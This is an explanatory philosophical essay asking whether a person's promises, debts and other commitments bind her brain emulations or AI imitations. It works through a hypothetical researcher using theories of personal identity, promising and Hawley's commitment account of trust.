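# Whether a person's promises and commitments bind their emulations and digital copies

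## What is a copy of a person, and what does a promise do?

When people sign contracts, borrow money, swear oaths or promise to meet a friend on Saturday, it is usually obvious who must keep the commitment, because the person who made it is the only candidate. Digital copying would add another candidate. If engineers reproduced a woman's mind in a computer, or trained an AI system to speak and act as she would, the result might have her memories, opinions and habits, but it is much less clear whether it would also be responsible for her debts.

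Philosophers have argued for centuries about what makes someone the same person over time, and for even longer about promises. Lawyers have rules for debts that remain when the debtor dies or that several people owe together. Hardly any of these writers had digital copies in mind, so applying their conclusions to copies is often the doubtful step.

One reason to copy a researcher is to get more of a mind that people already trust. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo on the forum LessWrong, examines the hope that brain emulation could scale up trusted human cognition while developers are building the first very capable AI systems. But much of people's trust in a researcher rests on her commitments. If those commitments don't bind her copy, the copy may not deserve the same trust.

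### Mara

Suppose a researcher called Mara has five commitments.

- She has signed a confidentiality agreement covering her employer's unpublished work.
- She has publicly pledged not to build a certain kind of system without outside review.
- She follows her field's norms on reporting results, including the disappointing ones.
- She owes a lender 90,000.
- She has promised a student that she will examine his thesis on a set day.

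A laboratory copies a woman one night. In the morning, the copy remembers her signature, her pledge, her loan, and the date of her examination. The rest of the copy's situation depends on how the laboratory made it.

### Three ways to copy a person

A "copy" of a person can be either a simulation or an emulation, a distinction that *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008). A simulation gives the same outputs as its target when it gets the same inputs, but it need not produce them in the same way. An emulation produces them by running the same internal causal process, down to some chosen level of biological detail. Max Schons, who led the project, says in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that emulating means "replicating the very architecture that gave rise to the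 behavior".

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model (a system that learns to predict text) trained on a person's diary. The model may write just as the diarist does. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. This matters for commitments. If Mara made her promise to the student in a corridor and never wrote it down, an emulation of her would remember it. A model trained on her papers and emails would not, and it might confidently describe a promise she never made.

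Current methods point towards **destructive emulation**. Researchers would first record the brain's activity while the person is alive. After death they would fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick, photograph every slice, trace the wiring from the images and build a computer model whose neurons behave as the recordings show. The slicing destroys the brain, so in this version of the story the original Mara is gone by the morning, when the laboratory has an emulation.

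Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. The largest piece of one that anyone has mapped in enough detail to show individual synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Researchers have fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells they identified in it, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons still finds it plausible that a human brain will run on a computer within the next few decades, though not the next few years.

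**Non-destructive emulation** would leave the original alive. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) imagines a brain scanner that works from outside the skull, as today's medical scanners do, but with enough resolution to record individual neurons and synapses. He saw no such technology coming. *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, a Brighter Side of News article about a review by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and others, reports that living brains still can't be scanned in that detail. Electron microscopy, the usual way to see synapses, generally needs dead, fixed tissue, and researchers have only much coarser images of living brains. Non-destructive emulation is probably the most remote of the three kinds of copying. It is also the most awkward for promises, because Mara and her emulation would both exist, and both would remember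 telling the student that they would be there.

**Imitation** doesn't require a brain. Someone gives a language model material about a person, either in its instructions or through further training. *InterviewSim* (2026) did this using more than 11,000 hours of interviews with 1,000 public figures. It found that further training captured a person's way of talking but was less accurate about facts than giving the model the transcripts. So an imitation may sound exactly like Mara but be wrong about how much she owes. Such imitations already exist, and the person imitated is often alive and able to dispute what they say.

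Some cases fall between these. Chalmers describes "reconstructive uploading", in which a far more capable AI rebuilds a dead person's mind from brain scans, videos, writings and the testimony of people who knew them. This uses much the same material as an imitation but aims to reproduce the brain's organisation as well as the person's conduct. If it succeeded, the result would be an emulation. Chalmers also considers replacing a living brain neuron by neuron with artificial parts. This never produces a second candidate for being the original person, and he finds it very plausible that the original survives.

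### Being the same and being just alike

A good emulation would be very like Mara, but whether it would *be* Mara is a separate question. People use "identical" for both relations. *Personal Identity*, a textbook chapter from Broadview Press, distinguishes them with two examples. Two new dimes are identical in that they have the same characteristics, which philosophers call qualitative identity. George W. Bush is identical with the forty-third president of the United States in that they are one man, which philosophers call numerical identity.

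Being exactly alike and being the same person do not guarantee each other. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* points out, a person at one time may be exactly like a different person at another time, and may be quite unlike her own earlier self. Mara at forty has little in common with Mara at eight, but she is still the same human being. Chalmers asks his reader to imagine a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same kinds of thoughts and experiences. If somebody killed the twin, Chalmers would go on living, so the twin is not Chalmers.

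Evidence that someone is the same person is different from what makes her the same person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man in a crowd wearing a Yankees jacket. The jacket may be good enough evidence that he is your friend Larry, but Larry did not begin to exist when he first put it on. Memory has also been good enough evidence for most practical purposes, since anyone who vividly remembers signing a loan agreement almost certainly signed one. Once copying is possible, that inference fails, because a copy has the memory whether or not it signed.

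On the psychological view, which goes back to John Locke, a later person is the same as an earlier one if a chain of mental links joins them, so memory is part of what makes them the same person and not only evidence that they are. The single links (a memory of an earlier experience, an intention formed yesterday and carried out today, a lasting belief or trait) are *psychological connections*, and people can have more or fewer of them. An overlapping chain of such links is *psychological continuity*. Mara at eighty may remember nothing from the age of eight, but if she remembers being forty, and at forty remembered being eight, a chain still joins her to her eight-year-old self. An emulation of Mara would have many such links to her. Biological theorists, who tie a person's survival to a living brain or body, would say these links do not make it her.

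### The parts of a promise

The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential American summary of contract law that Open Casebook's *Introduction* reproduces in part, defines a promise as a display of intention to act or refrain from acting in a specified way. The display must justify the other person in understanding that "a commitment has been made". The person who displays the intention is the *promisor*, and the person it is addressed to is the *promisee*. A third person who stands to gain from the performance is only a *beneficiary*. In the thesis example, Mara is the promisor, the student is the promisee, and the content of the promise is that she will examine this thesis on this day. The student's supervisor, who would like the thesis finished, is at most a beneficiary.

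The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) describes several features that set the resulting obligation apart from other moral duties. Everyone owes everyone the duty not to harm them, but Mara owes the examination to the student alone. She also took on the obligation by choice, since nobody has to make promises, though people must keep the ones they make. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a promise as transferring a kind of limited authority, so the student now has a say over what Mara does in this one matter. The student also had to accept the promise, which the philosopher Stephen Darwall compares to a gift that the other person can refuse.

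The student's authority includes the power to *release* Mara from her promise. If he tells her not to bother, she no longer owes him the examination. Mara can't release herself, and neither can the student's supervisor. Thomas Scanlon includes this power in the central principle of his widely discussed theory of promising, under which a promisor must do what she promised unless the promisee consents to her not doing it. Theorists disagree about why promises bind. Some appeal to a power that people have over their own obligations, others to a social practice or to the expectations that a promise creates.

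A promisor who breaks a promise may still owe the promisee something. On Scanlon's view, the promisor wrongs the promisee even if the promisee loses nothing. Where there is a loss, contract law has three ways of measuring what the promisor must pay, set out in a course outline from NYU Law. Suppose Mara stays at home, the student has spent 400 on travel, and he would have won a prize of 3,000 by passing on the agreed day.

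- *Expectation* damages put him where he would have been if she had kept her word, so she would owe him 3,000. (He would have spent the 400 in any case.)
- *Reliance* damages put him where he would have been if she had never promised, so she would owe him 400.
- *Restitution* returns whatever the promisor received. The student gave Mara nothing, so there is nothing to return. The lender is the plainer case, because he handed over money.

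Courts do not always award the largest figure. A comment in the Restatement, which Open Casebook's *Promissory estoppel* reprints, allows a judge to limit the remedy to restitution or to what the promisee lost by relying on the promise. (Whether a court would hear the student's complaint at all is another matter.)

### Predictions, vows and the duties of a job

Several things resemble promises but work differently, and a *prediction* is the easiest to mistake for one. If Mara had told a journalist that she didn't expect ever to build the kind of system in question, she would have been predicting her own conduct. If she then built it, she would have been wrong about herself, but she would not have broken her word to anyone. Her colleagues might make the same prediction about her or her copy, but however accurate their predictions are, a prediction gives nobody the right to demand that it come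 true.

A *vow* may lack a promisee. Thomas Aquinas thought of vows as promises to God, but recent accounts mostly don't rely on God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two of them. Kyle Fruh takes oaths to be a distinct kind of voluntary obligation that has no promisee, and Alida Liberman takes vows and oaths to be resolutions that admit no exceptions. Both views leave a puzzle about release. Thomas Hobbes argued that nobody can be bound to himself alone, because whoever can bind can also release, and a man who can release himself whenever he likes isn't bound.

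This makes Mara's public pledge hard to classify. If she made it to no one in particular, it looks like a vow, and it's unclear who could release her from it. If she made it to her colleagues, and they accepted it and planned around it, it looks more like a promise to them, and they could release her. It may not be clear from the wording which it was.

Mara never promised to follow the norms on reporting results. They apply to her because she does research in that field, and they would stop applying if she left it. Hart allowed for duties like these when he wrote that special rights can arise from a relationship between people as well as from a transaction. The philosopher Katherine Hawley uses "commitment" broadly enough to cover all five items on Mara's list.

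### The exact question

If Mara had a commitment when the laboratory copied her, does the copy have that commitment too, solely because Mara had it?

The last condition matters because the copy might have its own reasons to behave as Mara should. Leaking her employer's secrets could hurt people, which would count against leaking them no matter who signed the agreement. The copy might also take on her commitments by a new act, such as telling the lender that it will pay. That would be *ratification*, and the copy would then owe something because of its own act. The difficult case is a copy that has ratified nothing and sincerely says that it clearly remembers the loan but that the loan is Mara's to repay.

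Mara's own obligations are easier to determine, at least when she survives. She still owes everything she owed the night before, because the lender has not released her and making an emulation does not seem to release her.

Chalmers discusses a related case in which a machine copies the brain of a man called Dave without harming it, so that there are now two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. He thinks it natural to say that BioDave has a right to Dave's possessions and friends and that DigiDave does not, and to explain this by saying that BioDave is Dave. He considers only rights, not obligations. It would take a further argument to show that DigiDave, who has no claim on Dave's savings, doesn't owe Dave's bills either, because the people Dave owes have their own interests in the answer.

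Whether a copy's promise binds the original is a different question. Suppose the copy tells a colleague, without Mara's knowledge, that she will review his grant application. If she owes him a review, it must be because the copy had some authority to speak for her, as an agent can sign for a client. No such authority is involved in the loan case, where the copy remembers the promise as its own and the person who made it had no idea that a copy would ever exist.

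## Why does trust in a copy depend on what it is committed to?

Mara's copy knows everything she knew about her employer's unpublished work, and her manager has to decide whether to give it a network connection. Mara never leaked anything and the copy is very like her, so he could predict that it probably won't leak either. He might still hesitate to say he trusts it, since his trust in Mara rests partly on an agreement that may not cover the copy.

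According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers conclude that trust is reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree about what the factor is. If a person relies on a shelf to hold a vase and the shelf gives way, she will be annoyed, but it would be strange for her to feel betrayed, as she might if a friend had promised to look after the vase and dropped it.

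The philosopher Katherine Hawley argued that commitment distinguishes trust from mere reliance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells her example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch to work because he is bad at judging quantities. You rely on him by eating what he leaves, but he has never committed to feeding you, so you have no complaint if he stops. Now suppose that the two of you like eating together, he describes what he will bring tomorrow, and you say how much you are looking forward to it. If he then brings nothing, he probably owes you an apology.

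Hawley defined trust and distrust in the paper *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014) and kept those definitions in her book *How To Be Trustworthy* (2019). You trust someone to do something when you believe they are committed to doing it and you rely on them to do it, and you distrust them when you believe they are committed to doing it but don't rely on them to do it. Hawley takes her sense of reliance from Richard Holton, for whom relying on someone to do something means acting on the supposition that they will do it. You can rely on someone while doubting that they will do it, but not while convinced that they won't.

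A commitment in this sense is not a state of mind. Harry Lewendon-Evans's review of *How To Be Trustworthy* gives the example of a guest who accepts a party invitation and then can't be bothered to go. She is still committed to going, though she no longer wants to. If the same is true of copies, an emulation of Mara might feel bound by the confidentiality agreement when it isn't, or feel free of it when it is bound. Engineers who knew all its intentions would learn a lot about how it would behave, but they still wouldn't know what it was committed to.

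People can also trust someone to keep a promise to somebody else. Hawley imagines a parent whose daughter's friend has promised the daughter a lift home from a party. The parent relies on this promise and drinks several glasses of wine, and so trusts the friend. In the same way, the student's supervisor can trust Mara to examine the thesis, though Mara promised the supervisor nothing.

### The argument from distrust

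Many of Hawley's rivals say the extra factor in trust is a motive. Annette Baier held that when we trust people we rely on their goodwill towards us. Russell Hardin held that we rely on their interest in keeping up a relationship with us. Hawley's main objection is that these theories get distrust wrong.

Distrust is more than the absence of trust. According to a University of St Andrews summary of her work, most of us don't rely on our friends to buy us champagne five days a week, but it would be odd, or even cruel, to say that we distrust them. People also mind being distrusted. A colleague may be hurt to learn that you distrusted her for no good reason, but not to learn that you left her alone because she was busy.

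If trust is reliance plus an expectation of goodwill, then distrust ought to be non-reliance plus an expectation of ill will. Hawley gives counterexamples in both directions. You may distrust someone because he is careless, or because he lies to get what he wants, without thinking that he wishes you harm. Conversely, suppose an honourable woman is campaigning to have you imprisoned for crimes you did commit. She bears you ill will and you can't count on her help, but she is open about what she is doing, so you have no reason to distrust her.

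On the commitment account, trusting and distrusting someone to do something both involve believing that she is committed to doing it. They differ only in whether you rely on her to do it. If you don't believe she is committed, neither trust nor distrust is appropriate. For example, if you don't think your friends are committed to bringing champagne, you can choose not to rely on them for it without distrusting them.

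Motives hardly matter on this account. Someone who meets her commitments out of pride or fear of a fine is trustworthy on those matters, and you can trust her without supposing that the commitment itself motivates her. This makes copies easier to think about, because we can ask whether a copy deserves trust without first showing that it means well.

### Trustworthiness as a clean record

Hawley defines trustworthiness negatively, as avoiding unfulfilled commitments. *Trustworthiness*, a chapter of her 2019 book, explains that this takes caution about making new commitments as well as diligence in meeting existing ones. Someone with excellent intentions can be untrustworthy because she says yes to everybody. In a post titled *(Un)trustworthiness and (In)competence*, Hawley (2015) granted that honesty and good will come to mind first, and added knowledge. On her view, people must not take on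 more than they are competent to do.

One worry is that this makes trustworthiness too easy. A man who never promises anything never breaks a promise, but he may be a useless friend. Hawley replied that friendship and work bring what she called *meta-commitments*, commitments to take on further commitments. Mara's university post, for instance, presumably commits her to agreeing to examine some theses, though not any particular ones. If she turned down every student who asked, she would break no promise to any of them but would still fail to meet a commitment.

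### Mara's copy, case by case

Hawley's account was about people, and this report, not Hawley, applies it to Mara's copy. Suppose the manager gives the copy a network connection, and within a week it posts the employer's unpublished results on a public site.

If the confidentiality agreement binds the copy, the copy has failed to meet a commitment and is untrustworthy on this matter. This is true even if it sincerely believed that the agreement bound only Mara, though that belief might reduce its blame. If it had kept the secrets, even out of indifference to them, it would have been trustworthy here.

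If the copy is not bound, it was unreliable but not untrustworthy. In Hawley's Wild West example, two armed strangers meet in the desert, where nobody has promised, even implicitly, to respect anyone's life. If one shoots the other, he shows many vices, but not untrustworthiness, because he had no commitment to let the other live. Hawley adds that he still had an obligation to do so. Similarly, the unbound copy may have behaved very badly, if the leak hurt people, but it has not broken a commitment to the employer.

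If the copy was bound, the leak is evidence about how it treats its commitments in general, and the manager would be foolish to accept its promise about the next project. If it wasn't bound, the leak shows that it doesn't much care about his secrets, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the copy would keep a promise of its own, so asking for one might be a reasonable next step.

Hawley's account gives a more uncomfortable result if the copy is bound by a commitment it can't keep. Suppose the copy owes the lender 90,000 from the moment it starts running and has no bank account or salary. People who are over-committed usually agreed to too much and could have been more careful. The copy agreed to nothing and had no chance to be careful, so it would be untrustworthy about the loan through no choice of its own.

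Hawley might have accepted this. A University of St Andrews notice of her book *How to be Trustworthy* (2019) reports her view that people in difficult circumstances face greater obstacles to being trustworthy, which suggests that "untrustworthy" need not always be an accusation. Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion are gentler. They take trustworthiness to be a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a bad environment can mask this disposition without removing it. A copy that would pay if it had money would then be trustworthy all along. On either view, the lender shouldn't count on the money. The difference between the views matters later, if the copy finds paid work and asks him for a second loan.

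A copy with no commitments has none to break, so its clean record is no reason to admire it. There would also be nothing to trust it to do, because nobody could correctly believe that it was committed to anything. This condition would probably not last long. According to Hawley's abstract of *How To Be Trustworthy*, asserting something involves promising to speak truthfully. If a copy can make assertions, it acquires a commitment entirely its own when it first tells a colleague that the analysis is finished.

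Trust in a copy can also depend on its meta-commitments, which are commitments to take on other commitments. Suppose a copy took over Mara's post, along with her office and her students. It might owe the student nothing under her promise and still be committed to taking on the sort of work that the post involves. If it then refused to adopt any of her commitments, it could be untrustworthy even though it had inherited none of them.

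### Commitments that nobody asked for

Hawley uses "commitment" broadly, so promises are only one source of commitments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her as saying that they can be "conferred by roles and external circumstances" and can be "welcome or unwelcome". A best friend may never have promised to be there when things go badly, but you can reasonably feel betrayed if she isn't. Matthew Festenstein (2020), in *Political Trust, Commitment and Responsiveness*, applies a similar idea to politicians, whose commitments come from their offices as well as their pledges.

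So a copy can't clear itself merely by showing that it never promised anything. It may have commitments because of the work it does or the position it occupies, and it may have them while objecting to them. (What this means for the duties of a researcher in particular needs separate treatment.)

But this breadth doesn't settle the question about Mara's loan. The lender might say that remembering the borrowing and having the borrower's character is the sort of external circumstance that confers a commitment, and the copy might disagree. Both views are consistent with Hawley's account, because she didn't analyse commitment into simpler parts. As Lewendon-Evans notes, she showed what she meant through examples, and none of the well-known ones involves a being that remembers making somebody else's promise. Whether the promise *is* somebody else's depends on what makes a person last through time,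 the subject of an earlier book by Hawley.

Broad accounts of commitment also face a criticism, raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that it is unclear how much anyone can predict from a commitment that is implicit or unwelcome. Mara chose to borrow the money knowing that she would have to repay it, which is some reason to expect that she will. A copy that came into existence already in debt made no such choice, so we lack that reason to expect it to repay. If we attribute commitments to copies more broadly, then learning that a copy has one gives us less reason to trust it.

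### Believing wrongly that a copy is bound

On Hawley's definition, whether you trust someone depends on what you *believe* about her commitments, and beliefs can be false. In *Trusting What Ought to Happen* (2022), the philosopher Jonathan Tallant varies the desert meeting by supposing that one of the strangers wrongly believes that fellow travellers are committed not to shoot each other, and leaves his gun in its holster. By Hawley's definition he trusts the other man, although his trust is not appropriate.

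Mara's manager could easily be in this position. The copy talks like Mara and refers to "my agreement", and everything he knows about the agreement he learned from dealing with her. If he believes that it binds the copy, and acts on that belief, he trusts the copy. If the copy is not bound and leaks, he will feel betrayed. He will be mistaken about that too, because the copy broke no commitment, although he has lost just as much as if it had.

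If the copy notices the manager's mistake and says nothing, it may become committed in much the same way as the colleague in the lunch example. The colleague never said "I promise", but he let someone make plans around him in a conversation they were both part of. Similarly, the copy lets the manager hand over one confidential file after another, knowing why he feels safe. His false belief that the copy is committed would then gradually become true, though the commitment would come from the copy's own conduct rather than being inherited from Mara.

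The copy could prevent this by telling the manager that it will probably keep his secrets but that he shouldn't regard this as a commitment. This would be unnerving to hear, but he would know that the copy hadn't committed itself. Hawley describes a similar case, in which a partner relies on her to make dinner every night but knows that she would hate him to turn it into a matter of trust.

### Tallant's objections and his repair

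In an earlier paper, *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* (2017), Tallant objects to Hawley's definition of distrust with examples of people who have no need to rely on someone they believe is committed. A shopper called Hilary knows that an online retailer has promised delivery by Christmas and is fully confident that it will deliver, but she buys from a local shop to support local business. Because she believes the retailer is committed and doesn't rely on it, Hawley's definition implies that she distrusts it, though she plainly doesn't. In another example, two friends each offer to water Ethel's plants. She chooses Alistair because he has been having a hard time and the routine would do him good, not because she distrusts Alice.

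This problem would come up constantly with copies. Suppose Mara and her emulation are both willing to examine the thesis, and the student believes, rightly or not, that both are committed to doing so. He needs only one examiner, so he asks Mara. Hawley's wording then implies, absurdly, that he distrusts the emulation and would distrust any further copies.

Tallant's repair has two parts:

- You distrust someone only if your not relying on her is *due to reservations* about whether you could.
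- You can trust someone without relying on her, provided you believe that she is committed and that you could rely on her if you called on her.

With these changes, the student can trust Mara and her emulation equally and still ask only one of them. The repair is modest, and I see no reason for Hawley to have resisted it.

Jason D'Cruz's example of a financier is harder to deal with. The financier believes that borrowers are committed to repaying their loans, and he buys insurance that pays him if they default. Because he has reservations about the borrowers, he still seems to count as distrusting them even with Tallant's repair, but D'Cruz thinks this is the wrong way to describe someone placing a bet.

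Tallant later came to think that the commitment account needed replacing, partly because of the case of Elizabeth, who has ordered food for an important work dinner. When it is too late to change her plans, a friend tells her that the delivery company is sincere but hopeless. She still believes that the company is committed and still depends on it, but she no longer trusts it. This objection seems weaker than the one about Hilary. Elizabeth now firmly believes that the food won't come, and on the notion of reliance that Hawley borrowed from Holton, a person can't rely on something happening if she is convinced it won't. Hawley could say that Elizabeth has stopped relying on the company and just has no alternative to it.

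Tallant instead proposes the Ought Account, on which you trust someone to do something if you believe that she *ought* to do it and would do it if you called on her. "Ought" can be moral, as when someone ought to keep a promise, or predictive, as when a sound ladder ought to hold your weight.

If Tallant is right, somewhat less depends on whether a copy inherits commitments. The manager could trust an unbound copy not to leak if he believed that leaking would be wrong because of the people it would hurt. He could also trust the copy in the predictive sense, because something so like Mara can be expected to behave as she does. A laboratory that says it trusts its emulations may mean it only in this sense. The loan is different because it is hard to see why the copy morally ought to repay it, except that Mara borrowed the money. The lender therefore has to ask whether her obligation passes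 to the copy under either account.

Andrew Kirton raises another objection with the case of an enlisted man whose ship had sunk. The man trusted the navy rescuers to ignore their commitment to save officers first, since the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats while the enlisted men were struggling in the water. The rescuers saved the officers first anyway, and he felt betrayed. A colleague might similarly trust Mara's copy to break the confidentiality agreement if the unpublished work turned out to be dangerous. If the copy kept quiet, it would have met every commitment that matters on Hawley's account, but the colleague might still feel let down.

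### Trust in institutions, or only reliability?

Hawley doubted that her account of trust should extend to everything that makes commitments. In a 2017 paper she argued that the distinction between trust and reliance doesn't carry over to groups such as companies and governments, and that reliability may be all we need from them. Matthew Bennett's *Trusting groups* (2023) sets out her reasons. She thought that an organisation's statements come from its internal mechanisms and are not freely chosen as a person's words are. She also thought that when we seem to resent an organisation, we usually resent particular people in it or the wider society.

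After BP's negligence in the Deepwater Horizon oil spill killed 11 workers, many people were furious with the company. Critics of corporate responsibility argue that such anger makes little sense. To resent someone, they say, is to demand that they feel the pain they caused, and a company can't feel anything. Bennett thinks these doubts have merit, but that trust in groups can survive them. On his view, we trust someone when we rely on them because we judge their commitments, and their capacity to act on them, favourably, and some groups have both. A corrupt politician may rely on the courts being too weak to catch him, but we wouldn't say he trusts them, because his reliance doesn't rest on such a judgment.

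The dispute matters for copies because some of them may be more like BP than like Mara. If a company runs an imitation of her, its words are fairly literally the output of internal mechanisms. By Hawley's reasoning, people might do better to ask how reliable the imitation is, and to trust or distrust the people who run it. By Bennett's, people would have to establish that a copy has commitments and can act on them before trusting it, but not that it could feel guilty about a leak.

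## Did the copy make the original's promise?

Suppose Mara's emulation refuses to repay the lender. It could argue that a promise binds only the person who made it, and that Mara made this one, so the emulation owes nothing unless it *is* Mara. On this argument, it doesn't matter how clearly the emulation remembers signing.

The argument uses "is" to mean numerical identity, and it has old support. John Locke called "person" a forensic term, a word for assigning actions and their merit to whoever performed them. Joseph Butler and Thomas Reid rejected his theory of what makes someone the same person. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005), they agreed with him that identity grounds moral responsibility, and Reid called identity "the foundation of all rights and obligations".

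If they were right, the lender needs a theory of personal identity. Philosophers have produced several, which imply different answers about Mara's copy. None of these theories was written about the debts of emulations, so the answers below extend them to a new case.

### One person and two later people

Most of the difficulty comes from cases with more than one copy. In the usual fission thought experiment, surgeons divide a person's brain and put each half into a new body. Each half holds all the person's memories and traits, so two people wake up remembering the whole earlier life. A laboratory could get much the same result by running Mara's emulation on two computers, one in Oslo and one in Lima.

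It is tempting to say that both copies are Mara, but the logic of identity rules this out:

1. Suppose the Oslo copy is Mara.
2. Suppose the Lima copy is also Mara.
3. Then the Oslo copy is the Lima copy, because two things that are each identical to a third are identical to each other.
4. But they are plainly not the same person. One can be bored while the other is laughing, and deleting one would leave the other running.

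So at least one of the two suppositions is false. De Freitas and Rips make the same point with a childhood photograph in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?* (2024). If a 30-year-old academic and a 30-year-old entertainer are in the same room, they are two people, so the child in the photograph can't have grown up to be both of them.

Saying that only the Oslo copy is Mara would be arbitrary, since the Lima copy has the same claim. Philosophers can hold that neither copy is Mara, or that one of them is although nothing we can observe shows which. Or they can look for a way in which both copies signed the loan agreement without being each other.

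Reid had already used this logical rule against Locke. He imagined a general who remembers being a young officer but has forgotten a boyhood theft that the officer still remembered. Psychological continuity deals with that case, because an overlapping chain of memories joins the general to the boy. But Mara's chain, unlike the general's, branches and so has two ends.

### Souls and animals

Butler and Reid held that a person is a lasting substance and that memory is only evidence of who someone is. More recently, Richard Swinburne has defended a similar view, that each person has a soul and goes wherever that soul goes. Philosophers call this a *further-fact* view because it makes identity a fact beyond all the facts about brains, bodies and memories.

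The lecture notes *What am I?* say that this kind of view seems to avoid the problem of fission, and that some of its defenders have argued for it on that basis. If a soul can't divide, at most one of the two copies can be Mara. Roderick Chisholm likewise held that the original person survives fission as one of the two later people, though we don't know which.

This is consistent, but it doesn't help the lender much. If Mara's soul went to Oslo, the Oslo copy borrowed his money and the Lima copy only seems to remember borrowing it. Both would tell him the same story with equal sincerity, and no test could distinguish them. Even with a single copy, he couldn't find out whether the soul had moved to the computer. Butler objected that on Locke's theory tomorrow's self would be only "another like self or person coming in its room, and mistaken for it". He thought this absurd as an account of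 ordinary life, but it would describe Mara's emulation rather well if her soul had stayed behind.

The lender's question has a much clearer answer under *animalism*, the view of Eric Olson and others that each of us is a human animal, which lasts as long as its biological life continues. A destructive scan kills the animal that signed the agreement. The emulation isn't an animal and didn't exist until the morning, so it has made no promises. If the scan leaves Mara unharmed, she alone made her promises.

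The usual objection to animalism involves a criminal who donates his cerebrum, the part of the brain that carries his memories and character. The recipient wakes up remembering the crime and looking forward to getting away with it. On the animalist view the criminal is the body left behind, so if responsibility requires identity, the recipient deserves no punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this hard to believe. David DeGrazia, who defends a biological view, replies that there is much less of a problem "in the world as we know it", where minds aren't separated from their bodies. That reply is of little help here, because this question is about copying minds.

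Olson's bolder reply is that responsibility may not require identity, so perhaps the recipient can be answerable for what the donor did without being the donor. But an animalist who says this can no longer argue that the copy owes the lender nothing because it didn't borrow the money.

### Theories that go by the mind

According to the best-known modern descendant of Locke's theory, a later person is the same as an earlier one if and only if they are *uniquely* psychologically continuous. The word "uniquely" is the no-branching clause, which is there to handle fission, where one person splits into two. If only one later person is continuous with Mara, that person is Mara, but if two are, neither is.

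Whether an emulation is Mara depends on what may cause the psychological continuity between them. Derek Parfit distinguished a narrow version of the psychological criterion of identity, which requires the normal cause (the same brain carrying on), from wider versions that allow any reliable cause or any cause at all. No emulation is Mara on the narrow version, but a single emulation made by a destructive scan is Mara on the wider ones, and so owes the 90,000.

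Robert Nozick proposed a more flexible rule, on which a later thing is the same as an earlier one only if it is its *closest continuer*. Woike, Collard and Hood (2020), in *Putting your money where your self is*, lay the rule out as a series of decisions:

- If nothing later continues the original at all, the original is gone.
- If something does but it isn't close enough, the original is also gone. (Their example is a ship that burns to ash while some fish happen to swim along its planned route. The fish are the only candidate, but nobody would call them the ship.)
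- If one continuer is close enough and closer than its rivals, it is the original.
- If the best candidates tie, Nozick thinks it most plausible that the original no longer exists.

A single emulation of a dead Mara would probably pass these tests. An imitation trained on her emails might be her only continuer and still fail the second test. If Mara is alive, she is closer to her earlier self than any emulation, because she has the same body and brain as well as the same memories.

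On David Lewis's account in *Survival and Identity* (1976), both copies signed. Lewis thought of a person as spread out in time the way a road is spread out in space. Mara has temporal parts, or *stages*, such as Mara at eight and Mara last Monday. A person is a complete series of stages, each linked psychologically to all the others. If the series forks, there are two complete series and therefore two people. They share the stages before the fork, including the one that signed, just as two roads can share a stretch before they split.

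On this view, two people, the Oslo copy and the Lima copy, were sitting in Mara's chair when she signed the loan agreement. They shared one body then, so both of them signed and both borrowed the money. The view doesn't violate the logic of identity, because it counts them as different people even before the copying.

*Stage theory* also uses stages, but on this view a person is a single stage. Its main defenders are Hawley, in *How Things Persist* (2001), and Theodore Sider. A stage exists only briefly, so today's stage of Mara did not sign anything in March. Stage theorists say it is still true that she signed, because today's stage is suitably related to an earlier stage that was signing. Sider calls the earlier stage a *temporal counterpart* of the later one.

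Two later stages can have the same earlier counterpart, just as two sisters can have the same mother. So "it signed" can be true of both the Oslo copy and the Lima copy without the two being one person.

### The verdicts

The table shows who made Mara's promises according to each theory. It assumes that the copies are accurate emulations and, for the psychological theories, that a scan is an acceptable cause of continuity.

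| Theory | Destructive scan, one copy | Destructive scan, two copies | Copy made while Mara lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soul view | The copy, if her soul moved to it | At most one copy, and nobody can tell which | Presumably only Mara |
| Animalism | Not the copy | Neither copy | Only Mara |
| Psychological continuity without branching | The copy | Neither copy | Neither Mara nor the copy |
| Closest continuer | The copy, if close enough | Neither copy, if they tie | Only Mara |
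| Lewis's shared stages | The copy | Both copies | Both Mara and the copy |
| Stage theory | The copy | Both copies | Both Mara and the copy |

On most theories, a single copy made by a destructive scan did make the original's promise. Only animalism clearly implies that it didn't, though believers in souls may suspect the same. In the other two cases, the answers about who made the promise range from nobody to everybody.

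The third entry for psychological continuity follows from the theory, though it looks like a mistake. If Mara goes to sleep and the laboratory copies her without waking her, two people in the morning are continuous with the woman who went to bed, so under the clause neither of them is Mara. She would cease to exist merely because a machine copied her. Few people would accept this, so a defender has to say that continuity through a living brain counts for more than continuity through a scanner, which makes the theory much more like Nozick's.

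### A second copy that cancels a debt

Suppose the laboratory destroys Mara's brain in scanning it and starts the Oslo copy on Monday. According to the no-branching theory, this copy is Mara and owes the lender 90,000. On Friday a technician in Lima starts a second copy from the same scan. Two people are now continuous with Mara, so according to the theory neither is Mara and the lender no longer has a debtor, even though the Oslo copy may not know that the second copy exists.

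A debtor who understood the theory could escape the debt by ordering a second copy. It is also unclear whether the debt returns if the technician deletes the Lima copy on Saturday. If it does, the debt depends from day to day on what is running in another country. If it doesn't, one careless click has cancelled the debt permanently.

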